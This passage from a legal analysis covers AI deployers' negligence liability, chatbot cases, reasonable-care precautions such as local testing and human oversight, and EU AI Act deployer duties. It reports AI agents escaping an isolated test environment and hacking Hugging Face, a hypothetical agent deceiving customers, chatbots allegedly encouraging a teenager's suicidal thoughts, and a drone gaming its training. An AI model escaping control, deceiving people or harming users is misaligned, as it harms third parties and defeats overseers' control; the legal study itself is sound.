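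He writes about the developers of foundation models, but his reasoning also applies to deployers. The company that gave the agent its sales target and customer list had at least as much control over the risk as the firm that trained the model.

For ordinary mistakes, a wider duty would not bring back the indeterminate liability that Cardozo feared. If a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 people the wrong closing time, no new duty arises, because nothing resembling serious wrongdoing has happened. An agent that lies to customers also creates little risk of indeterminate liability. Its victims are the people it dealt with, their loss is the money they handed over, and the company's logs should show who they are. The class of victims could be very large without being indeterminate.

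The fear is more reasonable when conduct that looks criminal causes losses far away. Suppose an agent breaks into a payments company and shuts it down for a day. The company loses money, but so do thousands of shops that can't take cards, and then some of their suppliers. California's highest court considered a similar chain of losses in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Local businesses had sued over customers they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The court refused to recognise a duty, in part because it saw no workable line between the businesses that could claim and those that couldn't.

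Intentional torts mostly avoid this problem because they focus on the person the wrongdoer meant to harm or deceive. Courts would find an agent's intentions awkward to investigate, but they could ask whom the agent acted against, such as the owner of the account it emptied or the system it entered. This would allow a claim by the payments company but not by the shops. I think Ramakrishnan's proposal, with a limit like that, seems to survive the objection. For emotional injury, courts could also borrow the high thresholds of the American tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct and severe distress. Most people who merely had an upsetting conversation with a chatbot would then have no claim.

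The proposal would do little for the rejected applicant, because misreading a CV hardly resembles a crime. But the fear of owing a duty to an indeterminate class is a poor reason to deny her one, since an employer that receives 2,000 applications has the names of all 2,000 applicants. Better reasons for caution are that most applicants would have been rejected anyway, which makes each one's loss hard to value, and that discrimination statutes already deal with some of the worst treatment. Those statutes don't help someone whose application fails because the software misread a date.

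### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

The best-known ruling against a chatbot's operator concerned a small refund from Air Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, he could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

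In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. It held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was less reliable than another. Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

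A small-claims decision from Canada doesn't bind other courts, but an English court would probably reach the same result. Moffatt's loss was purely economic, and he could recover it because he had relied on a statement by a company he was doing business with. Slaughter and May report the Taskforce's view that a court would probably treat what a chatbot says on a business's website as a statement by or on behalf of that business. To decide whether the business was negligent, the court would then examine how it designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. According to A&O Shearman, a company is less likely to be responsible for the accuracy of output that it clearly presents as AI-generated and unreviewed. Moffatt's case might have been harder if Air Canada had put such a notice next to the chatbot's answer.

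In June 2026 a Munich court ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its search engine writes above the list of links. The ruling is of limited use in predicting when an English court would find a duty of care, because German courts don't apply *Caparo* or *Robinson*. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, search summaries can hurt the people they describe as well as those who read them. In England a person whom a summary falsely called a fraudster would normally sue for defamation, which doesn't depend on a duty of care. She would have to show that the deployer published the statement. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce thinks a business is more likely to count as the publisher if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public.

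### Garcia and Raine

Lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users involve physical harm, for which American law recognises duties of care more readily. In many states, including California, people must by default take reasonable care not to injure others, though courts make exceptions.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after long conversations with one of the chatbots. The claims in her case and several related ones included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, according to Fortune. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims, including negligence, to go ahead. The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so the decision established only that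 a company in Character.AI's position could owe a user a duty.

Unless the case is reopened, no court will decide whether Character.AI broke such a duty to Setzer. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January and that the court dismissed the case. The court gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings.

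*Raine v OpenAI* is ongoing. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. According to Mandagere, they argue that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, owed a duty to take measures to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than a hundred times. That reply mainly concerns whether the company took enough care, so a court could accept it and still find that OpenAI owed Adam a duty. It could also hurt OpenAI, because a system that repeatedly detected a crisis gave the company some means of knowing that he was at risk.

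At the end of January 2026, a judge in San Francisco ordered 13 such cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, to proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes eight of them based on the motion for coordination. Five of the eight are over deaths, and four argue negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. By August, the judge had appointed four co-lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable to the Raines.

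### People who never used the system

Two other American cases will test whether a chatbot's operator owes a duty of care to a person whom one of its users attacks. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates have brought separate negligence suits, one alleging that ChatGPT contributed to her death and the other that it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over his death while the state court deals with the suit over hers, according to Daily Journal. Only the suit over Adams's death is brought on behalf of a user's victim.

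In Florida, a woman is suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's answer that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Plaintiffs in such cases may rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot's operator has no professional relationship with its users, and a human may never have read the threat. But the operator may have software that scans conversations for signs of violence. If that software flagged a threat against a named person and the company did nothing, its position would be much closer to the therapist's.

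An autonomous agent may harm a stranger without any human attacker. According to Slaughter and May's summary, the Taskforce thinks a deployer could be liable for harm that AI causes by acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. This view is considerably stricter on deployers than its view of misuse by criminals. A company that sends out an agent and loses control of it looks more like the police officers who fell on Robinson than the ones who failed to reach Joanna Michael in time.

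California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of what should have been an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI was both developer and deployer because it was running its own models. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

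The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents it was testing escaped its control, but made only 27 of them public. Any of the 80-plus incidents that happened before July would be strong evidence that the company should have expected something similar. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on what went wrong.

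But the state is not suing in negligence, so the court may never decide whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Neither claim requires him to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular victim. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up related profits, return any money it obtained improperly, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation of the competition law by each defendant.

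If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have to overcome the rule on economic loss. The company says the agents gained access to five customer datasets, and it presumably spent heavily on investigating and repairing its systems, but nobody was physically hurt and a court might not treat copied data as damaged property. A person who did the same thing on purpose could face criminal charges as well as a civil claim. Hugging Face's situation is close to the one for which Ramakrishnan wants a wider duty. Under a rule limited to those the agents acted against, Hugging Face could sue, but a business that only lost time because the site was disrupted could not.

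## What counts as reasonable care when deploying AI?

A deployer breaches its duty of care when it falls below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable person in its position would have done. Courts have rarely had to decide what that requires of an organisation using AI. Most of the guidance comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, an FTC case against an American pharmacy chain, and hospitals that measured how well their software worked. These sources point to precautions at every stage, from deciding whether to use AI to switching it off when it does harm.

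### What other professionals would have done

English courts judge professionals largely by the practice of their peers. In 1954 doctors gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured both his hips. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. Forty years later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis.

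The *Bolam* test is likely to remain central when clinicians use AI, according to law firm Clyde & Co's commentary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A radiologist who relied on a tool that missed a tumour could call other radiologists to testify that they would have relied on it too. That evidence would carry less weight if none of their hospitals had tested the tool on scans from their own machines.

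The Taskforce describes reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and expects courts to consult industry guidance as well as experts. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the likely breaches the Taskforce names include failing to investigate a new or untested system before using it and failing to oversee its output. A professional who doesn't tell a client about the AI may also be in breach. Mandagere adds that telling the client doesn't excuse using the AI carelessly.

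The *Bolam* test applies to people exercising a professional skill. A shop that scans customers' faces must instead meet the ordinary standard of reasonable care, which leaves a judge freer to find that a whole industry has been careless.

### The precautions Rite Aid left out

From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The system compared shoppers with a database of tens of thousands of pictures and alerted staff when it found a match. Staff acting on false matches followed customers around, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. One of them searched an 11-year-old girl, CBS News reported. In December 2023 the FTC accused the company of failing to:

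- consider the harm that misidentification could do to customers, including the greater risk to some of them because of race or gender
- test the technology's accuracy before using it, or ask either supplier whether anyone else had
- keep poor-quality pictures out of the database
- check accuracy once the system was running, or track false matches and what staff did about them
- train staff properly and warn them that a match could be wrong
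- make sure that staff reported bad matches, after new software allowed them to

Rite Aid settled with the FTC and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. According to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023), the company disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot it had run in a limited number of stores and ended more than three years earlier. The FTC said the technology was used in hundreds of stores. No court tested the evidence, and the FTC's case concerned unfair business practices, so it sets no precedent in negligence. But in its complaint the FTC accused the company of ignoring foreseeable harm and taking no reasonable measures to prevent it, and an injured customer suing for negligence would have to prove much the same.

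### Deciding whether to use AI

A deployer can be careless even before it buys a system, by choosing AI for a task that its staff already do better or one where they can't correct mistakes. It can only find out whether the system does better by comparing it with the existing method. An employer whose recruiters wrongly reject one in five good applicants may have a sound reason to buy a tool that wrongly rejects one in ten, but few employers have measured how often their recruiters make this mistake.

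Reasonable care also applies to the choice of where to use a system. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but the FTC alleged that the company concentrated the technology in stores whose customers were likely to be Black, Asian or Latino, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. If so, even a system with equal error rates across racial groups would have led to more false accusations against those customers.

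Refusing to use AI can also be negligent, in the Taskforce's view. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives its three examples:

- a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost
- an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could read
- a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents

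Liability for failing to use a helpful technology predates AI. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Their radios didn't work, so the crews had missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied working radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an American appeal court held the owners liable, because an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Bolam* makes that argument harder in England, but a claimant could use *Bolitho* to argue that a hospital had no logical reason to go without a cheap and effective tool.

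A&O Shearman suggest that liability is likely only where the choice of tool could greatly affect the outcome. Even if a tool performed better on average in a trial, a doctor deciding whether to follow it has to consider how it performs at her own hospital and whether her patient resembles those in the trial.

### Checking the supplier

The simplest failure at this step is to ask the supplier nothing, as Rite Aid did. A less obvious one is to accept an accuracy figure without asking who measured it, on which people, and what they counted as a correct answer. A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why these questions matter.

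Epic, which makes hospital records software, released its sepsis prediction system in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The system scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an accuracy of 76% to 83%. This standard measure is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 50%. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's own hospital, where the model scored 63%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

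Part of the difference came from the definition of success, because Epic had built the model to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, and found that the model did no better than a coin toss. Hospitals that wanted an early warning were getting predictions based partly on what their own doctors already suspected. A buyer could have discovered this by asking what the inputs were and when they became available.

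### Testing on local patients

The Michigan hospital's results were worse than one would expect from the 63% figure. With the alarm set within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

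Other hospitals couldn't assume they would get the same results. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same model produced accuracy scores from 47% to 83%. These differences are the best argument for local testing, because a buyer couldn't have used the supplier's figures or another hospital's to predict where in that range its own results would fall.

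Those results are for an older version of the product. Epic released a second version in November 2022 and trains it on each site's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It scored 82% to 92% and beat the original at every site. Epic's own figures for the new version, 83% to 86%, were about right. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients first, so the study doesn't show how well it works without tuning. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

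In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Any that still use it will need a good explanation if a patient's lawyer asks why. They may also struggle to blame Epic for the lack of a local test, because Epic told Vaidya, a healthcare journalist, that its advice to customers is already in line with a 2026 review that recommended local validation.

Most American hospitals report that they do test. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records. The 2024 answers from those hospitals were:

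| Check | Did it for at least some models | Did it for all or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said outright that they don't test. The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health software, typically its chief information officer. The hospitals assessed themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. A hospital that ran one brief check could count as having tested.

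Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test AI models locally. Using 2023 survey data, researchers at the University of Minnesota found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them. Patients at other hospitals depend more on the supplier's claims. In a negligence case, the survey could help a patient whose hospital had done no testing, because it suggests that most other hospitals test their models.

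### Setting the threshold

Someone has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alert. All four health systems in the 2026 study could catch 60% of the sepsis cases it counted, but to do so the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients at Emory's setting, and Emory would have raised many more false alarms at Michigan's. Even with each using its own setting, Wong and colleagues' figures imply about 1,600 false alarms for every 10,000 patients at Michigan and about 600 at Emory.

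The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were included, the model would have caught about 42% of the hospital's cases. Staff who believed it caught 60% might watch new arrivals less closely, even though the model is least useful for those patients.

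A careless deployer leaves the alert threshold where the supplier set it, or chooses one without considering what happens after an alert. A false sepsis alarm may take up ten minutes of a nurse's time, but a false shoplifting alert may end with a customer being searched in front of their family, so shoplifting alerts need a much higher threshold. Even when the tool works as advertised, most of the people it flags may be innocent, as in the benefits example of the 99% accurate screening tool.

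### Training staff and relying on them to catch errors

Staff need to know how often the system is wrong, and in what circumstances. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had no reasonable basis to believe that any given match was likely to be accurate, yet kept telling store employees to act on matches. Clyde & Co advises hospitals to train clinicians before a tool goes into use. It also recommends that clinicians who consult a chatbot record what they asked and why they agreed with the answer.

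Many deployers rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, and some statutes require this check. The Taskforce thinks a professional who omits it is likely to be negligent. Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators around the world have instinctively turned to human oversight. But there is considerable evidence that people do it badly.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight most of them call for. He warned that such policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, and then to produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

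Two experiments from 2025 support him. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified job candidates of different races. Without AI advice, they chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors trained in using AI to diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT's advice. Doctors given sound advice scored about 85%, while those given advice with planted errors in three cases scored about 73%. Neither experiment put participants at risk of a lawsuit or a patient's death, and they might have been more careful if it had. But real reviewers are busier and see the same tool every day, which probably makes them less careful.

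People oversee AI poorly partly because most alarms are false. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, describes "alert fatigue" among doctors whose software warns them about drug interactions so often that they ignore it or turn it off. The software also records this, which gives a patient's lawyer useful evidence. Cars that drive themselves but hand control back in an emergency create a similar problem, because people find it hard to watch a machine for hours and then take over in seconds.

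A human operator may take the blame for a failure that the organisation designed. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was careless, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car that drove itself, which people are known to do badly.

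Selbst sees two ways for negligence law to respond. It could require unusual vigilance from anyone who uses such a tool, which would discourage use, or it could accept ordinary human inattention, which would leave more victims without compensation. This dilemma is most severe when the operator is the only defendant. A court can also ask whether the hospital or employer set up a check that an ordinary person could carry out.

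A deployer can test whether a human reviewer catches the system's errors by slipping cases with known errors into her work and counting how many she catches. If she catches 20 out of 100, the deployer can't reasonably treat her as its main safeguard. It should also have her read some cases that the system didn't flag, since otherwise she will never see a patient or applicant whom the system wrongly passed over.

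### Monitoring, complaints and switching the system off

Rite Aid's face recognition system raised more than 900 alerts for the same pictured person over five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle, according to CBS News. Counting the alerts for each picture would have shown that something was wrong, and it would have cost very little and required no understanding of face recognition.

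Monitoring is harder when the system changes what staff do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis partly on the basis of orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help create the evidence that it was right. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which is some reassurance. A deployer that only counts how often staff agree with its system can likewise mistake the system's influence on staff for accuracy.

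Complaints reveal errors that the deployer's own figures miss, but people can complain only if they know that something happened to them. The usual mistake is to treat each complaint as an isolated dispute. A store that apologises to one wrongly accused customer but leaves the mismatched picture in the database will probably accuse someone else. The FTC's order required Rite Aid to tell customers when it acted against them because of a biometric system, and to investigate their complaints and answer in writing. No experiment shows how much harm these steps prevent, so the case for them rests on examples such as the Dutch benefits scandal, in which parents protested for years before the authorities accepted that anything was wrong with the system.

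The order also required Rite Aid to stop using such a system if it couldn't control the risks. Stopping can be hard. Wong and colleagues explain that they could not test both sepsis models silently because the hospitals depended on them for patient care. Staff may also lose the skills they need to work without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found that after doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI for some colonoscopies, the share of their unaided examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

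A careful deployer decides in advance which results will make it suspend the system, who can give the order, and how staff will work without it. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group or person was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Several evaluators may catch more problems than one, but each may also expect another to act.

### The Hand formula

No deployer can take every possible precaution. The best-known rule for deciding how much is enough comes from Learned Hand, the American judge who also decided *The T.J. Hooper*. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) he considered whether a barge owner should have kept someone aboard a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Omitting the precaution is negligent if:

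*B* < *P* × *L*

The formula assumes the precaution prevents all the harm. When it prevents only part of the harm, the comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it would avoid.

Suppose an employer's CV-screening tool is expected to cause losses of €320,000 a year by wrongly rejecting applicants, and a yearly check costing €150,000 would prevent 60% of those losses. The check would prevent €192,000 in losses, which is more than it costs, so reasonable care requires it. If another company's billing chatbot is expected to cause losses of €100,000 a year, €20 for each of 5,000 customers, the same check would prevent only €60,000 in losses, so the company can leave it out.

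| | CV tool | Billing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the check | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Expected yearly loss without it | €320,000 | €100,000 |
| Loss prevented (60%) | €192,000 | €60,000 |
| Does the formula require it? | Yes | No |

The second answer could change with the circumstances. If one check had benefits lasting three years, it would prevent €180,000 of losses and the formula would require it. If the chatbot's developer could run the check once for ten similar companies, each company's share would be €15,000. Even if the formula does not require the check, it may require a smaller precaution, such as an email asking customers to check their bills, which might cost €5,000 and prevent a fifth of the losses, or €20,000.

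The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. If the €100,000 fell on five people instead of 5,000, each would lose €20,000, but the calculation would be the same. English judges weigh similar factors without using an equation, and they give more weight to the individual. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that a garage owner should have given goggles to a mechanic with one good eye, even if two-eyed mechanics didn't need them. The same year, in *Bolton v Stone*, it held that a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball, because balls rarely left the ground. But Lord Reid said that if the risk had been substantial, the difficulty of preventing it would have been no excuse.

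Some harms are hard to value in money. Most of the Rite Aid customers whom staff wrongly accused lost little money, so a calculation limited to financial losses would excuse almost any carelessness towards them. Small losses are also a problem because nobody will sue over €20, even when the precaution was cheap. The FTC's unfairness rule can help because it treats a small harm to many people as a substantial injury, though the FTC must still weigh that injury against any benefits to consumers or competition.

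Perhaps the largest problem is that a deployer that hasn't tested its system doesn't know *P* or *L*. It could argue that it had no reason to expect €320,000 in losses, and its ignorance would protect it. Courts can avoid this by treating testing itself as a precaution. Rite Aid could have asked its suppliers for their test results with a few emails, and it is hard to imagine an estimate of the harm low enough to justify not asking.

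### Errors that users cannot foresee

Selbst doubts that negligence law can cope with AI, even when deployers know that their tools make mistakes. He starts from the principle that the law blames only people who could have avoided the harm by taking more care. Many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people can't see, so a doctor often can't tell a mistake from a surprising but correct answer. She may know that a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, but not whether it is wrong about this patient. If using the tool was reasonable, the law must hold her liable for all its errors or for none. Selbst expects courts to choose none. The tool could then reduce injuries overall but leave people who are still injured with no claim.

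He accepts that users should catch absurd output. He retells the story of a drone that was trained to fly to the centre of a circle but learned to leave it, because its trainers would then carry it back to the middle. If the software had only advised a human pilot, the pilot would have been to blame for following its advice to leave the circle. Cases are harder when a wrong answer looks as plausible as a right one.

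One reply to Selbst's objection is to look at the organisation's decisions as well as the doctor's. A nurse at Michigan couldn't know which sepsis alerts were false, but the hospital could find out that 88% of the patients flagged didn't have sepsis. It could then raise the threshold, add a second check or stop using the model. Errors that can't be foreseen individually can be quite predictable across many cases, and most of the steps of care depend only on aggregate figures. This answers much of the objection where the deployer is an organisation with enough cases to measure, but it is less help to a patient whose doctor works in a small practice and buys a tool for occasional use.

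The law may also adapt as people learn where a tool fails. Selbst allows for this but thinks corporate secrecy, rapid change and differences between settings may prevent it. Epic's model partly supports his view, since hospitals used it for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and Epic replaced it the following year. But by 2026 researchers had published results for both versions from several hospitals, which is more evidence than judges have for many ordinary medical practices.

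In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes a test that avoids the question of foresight: an algorithm would count as negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose radiologists miss 10 cancers in every 100 and the AI tools in use miss 6. When AI reads a tenth of the scans, the combined rate is 9.6, so a new tool that misses 8 would pass. Once AI reads four-fifths of them, the rate falls to 6.8 and the same tool would fail. The standard rises as technology improves, and nobody has to explain why the tool missed a particular tumour. But a tool could pass on average while doing much worse for one group of patients. The test also applies to the algorithm and not to the hospital, which could use a good algorithm carelessly.

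None of these replies helps a patient injured by a well-chosen, well-tested tool that staff used properly. Clyde & Co expect her claim against the clinician to fail, and suggest that she may have to claim against the tool's developer or supplier instead. According to Mandagere, that claim may fail too if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. Her best hope in England might be the hospital's non-delegable duty, if courts read it broadly. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a regulatory scheme that would shift liability from the people who operate AI towards those whose choices shape the product.

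Selbst wrote about tools that advise a person. He assumed that each served a single purpose, so that a diagnostic tool could cause only the kinds of harm that misdiagnosis causes. AI agents that can browse, write code and make payments don't fit that assumption, and often no person is there to reject a bad instruction. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that an agent may do harm in a way that the user didn't fully choose and the developer didn't specifically foresee.

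*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that letting developers escape liability because the exact chain of events was novel or obscure misplaces responsibility. Selbst's account of the law, under which a claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant could foresee the precise manner of the harm, supports this. He also notes that if an AI could do anything, more kinds of harm might count as foreseeable.

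For agents, then, much of the argument about care may concern the limits the deployer set beforehand. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts treat a system's safety architecture as evidence of the care people took. A company that gives a purchasing agent a €500 spending limit and requires a manager to approve new suppliers doesn't need to predict how the agent will go wrong. A company that gives the same agent unrestricted access to its bank account can't easily claim that a large loss was unforeseeable.

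## What do statutes require of deployers, and what has been delayed or repealed?

A statute can set out in advance the steps a deployer must take, whereas a judge in a negligence case decides after the injury what the deployer should have done. A statute can also cover losses that negligence law mostly doesn't, such as a rejected job application. The EU and Colorado have written such duties for deployers, but few of them apply yet. The EU has postponed its main duties to the end of 2027, and Colorado repealed a general duty of care about six weeks before it was due to take effect. For now, Europeans whose applications are rejected by software get most of their protection from the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018.

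### Article 26: running a high-risk system

Most of the EU AI Act's deployer duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others are stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. A listed system can be exempt from high-risk status if it does only a narrow task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. A CV-ranking tool is therefore high-risk, because it profiles applicants.

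Under Article 26, an employer with such a tool must:

- follow the developer's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the tool, and if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and tell the developer and the regulator
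- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the tool on them
- tell people that they are subject to a tool that makes, or helps to make, decisions about them

Several of these duties match the steps of reasonable care, but Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to test a system on its own cases before relying on it. The Act leaves most testing to the developer. A hospital that had followed the recommended settings for Epic's first sepsis model could have met most of these duties and still missed two-thirds of its sepsis patients. If the developer's instructions include validating the model locally, Article 26 makes this a legal duty.

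When police use face recognition on recorded images, an extra rule bars them from taking a decision that legally harms someone based solely on the software's output. This rule might not have kept Robert Williams out of jail, because Detroit police could have argued that the photo line-up was further evidence. The city's later settlement is stricter on this point.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

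### Article 27: who must assess the effect on people's rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to write an impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how the deployer will handle complaints. The deployer then sends the results to the regulator.

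The Article 27 duty to assess an AI system's effect on people applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, so a supermarket chain can use AI to rank thousands of applicants without assessing the effect on them. It also excludes critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products, so a public hospital would have to assess software that decides who qualifies for care but not a tumour-detection tool regulated as a medical device. Under the Act, the developer should already have checked that tool.

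An assessment might have helped the Dutch parents. The tax administration would have had to name the groups its model put at risk, and people without Dutch nationality were an obvious one. It would also have had to write down how parents could complain. But Article 27 does not require deployers to consult the people affected, or to abandon a system because the assessment is unfavorable. Public authorities must put a summary of the findings in an EU database, though police and migration authorities use a section the public can't see. The Act also sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 27, so each country decides the penalty.

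### Article 86: explaining a decision

Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems.

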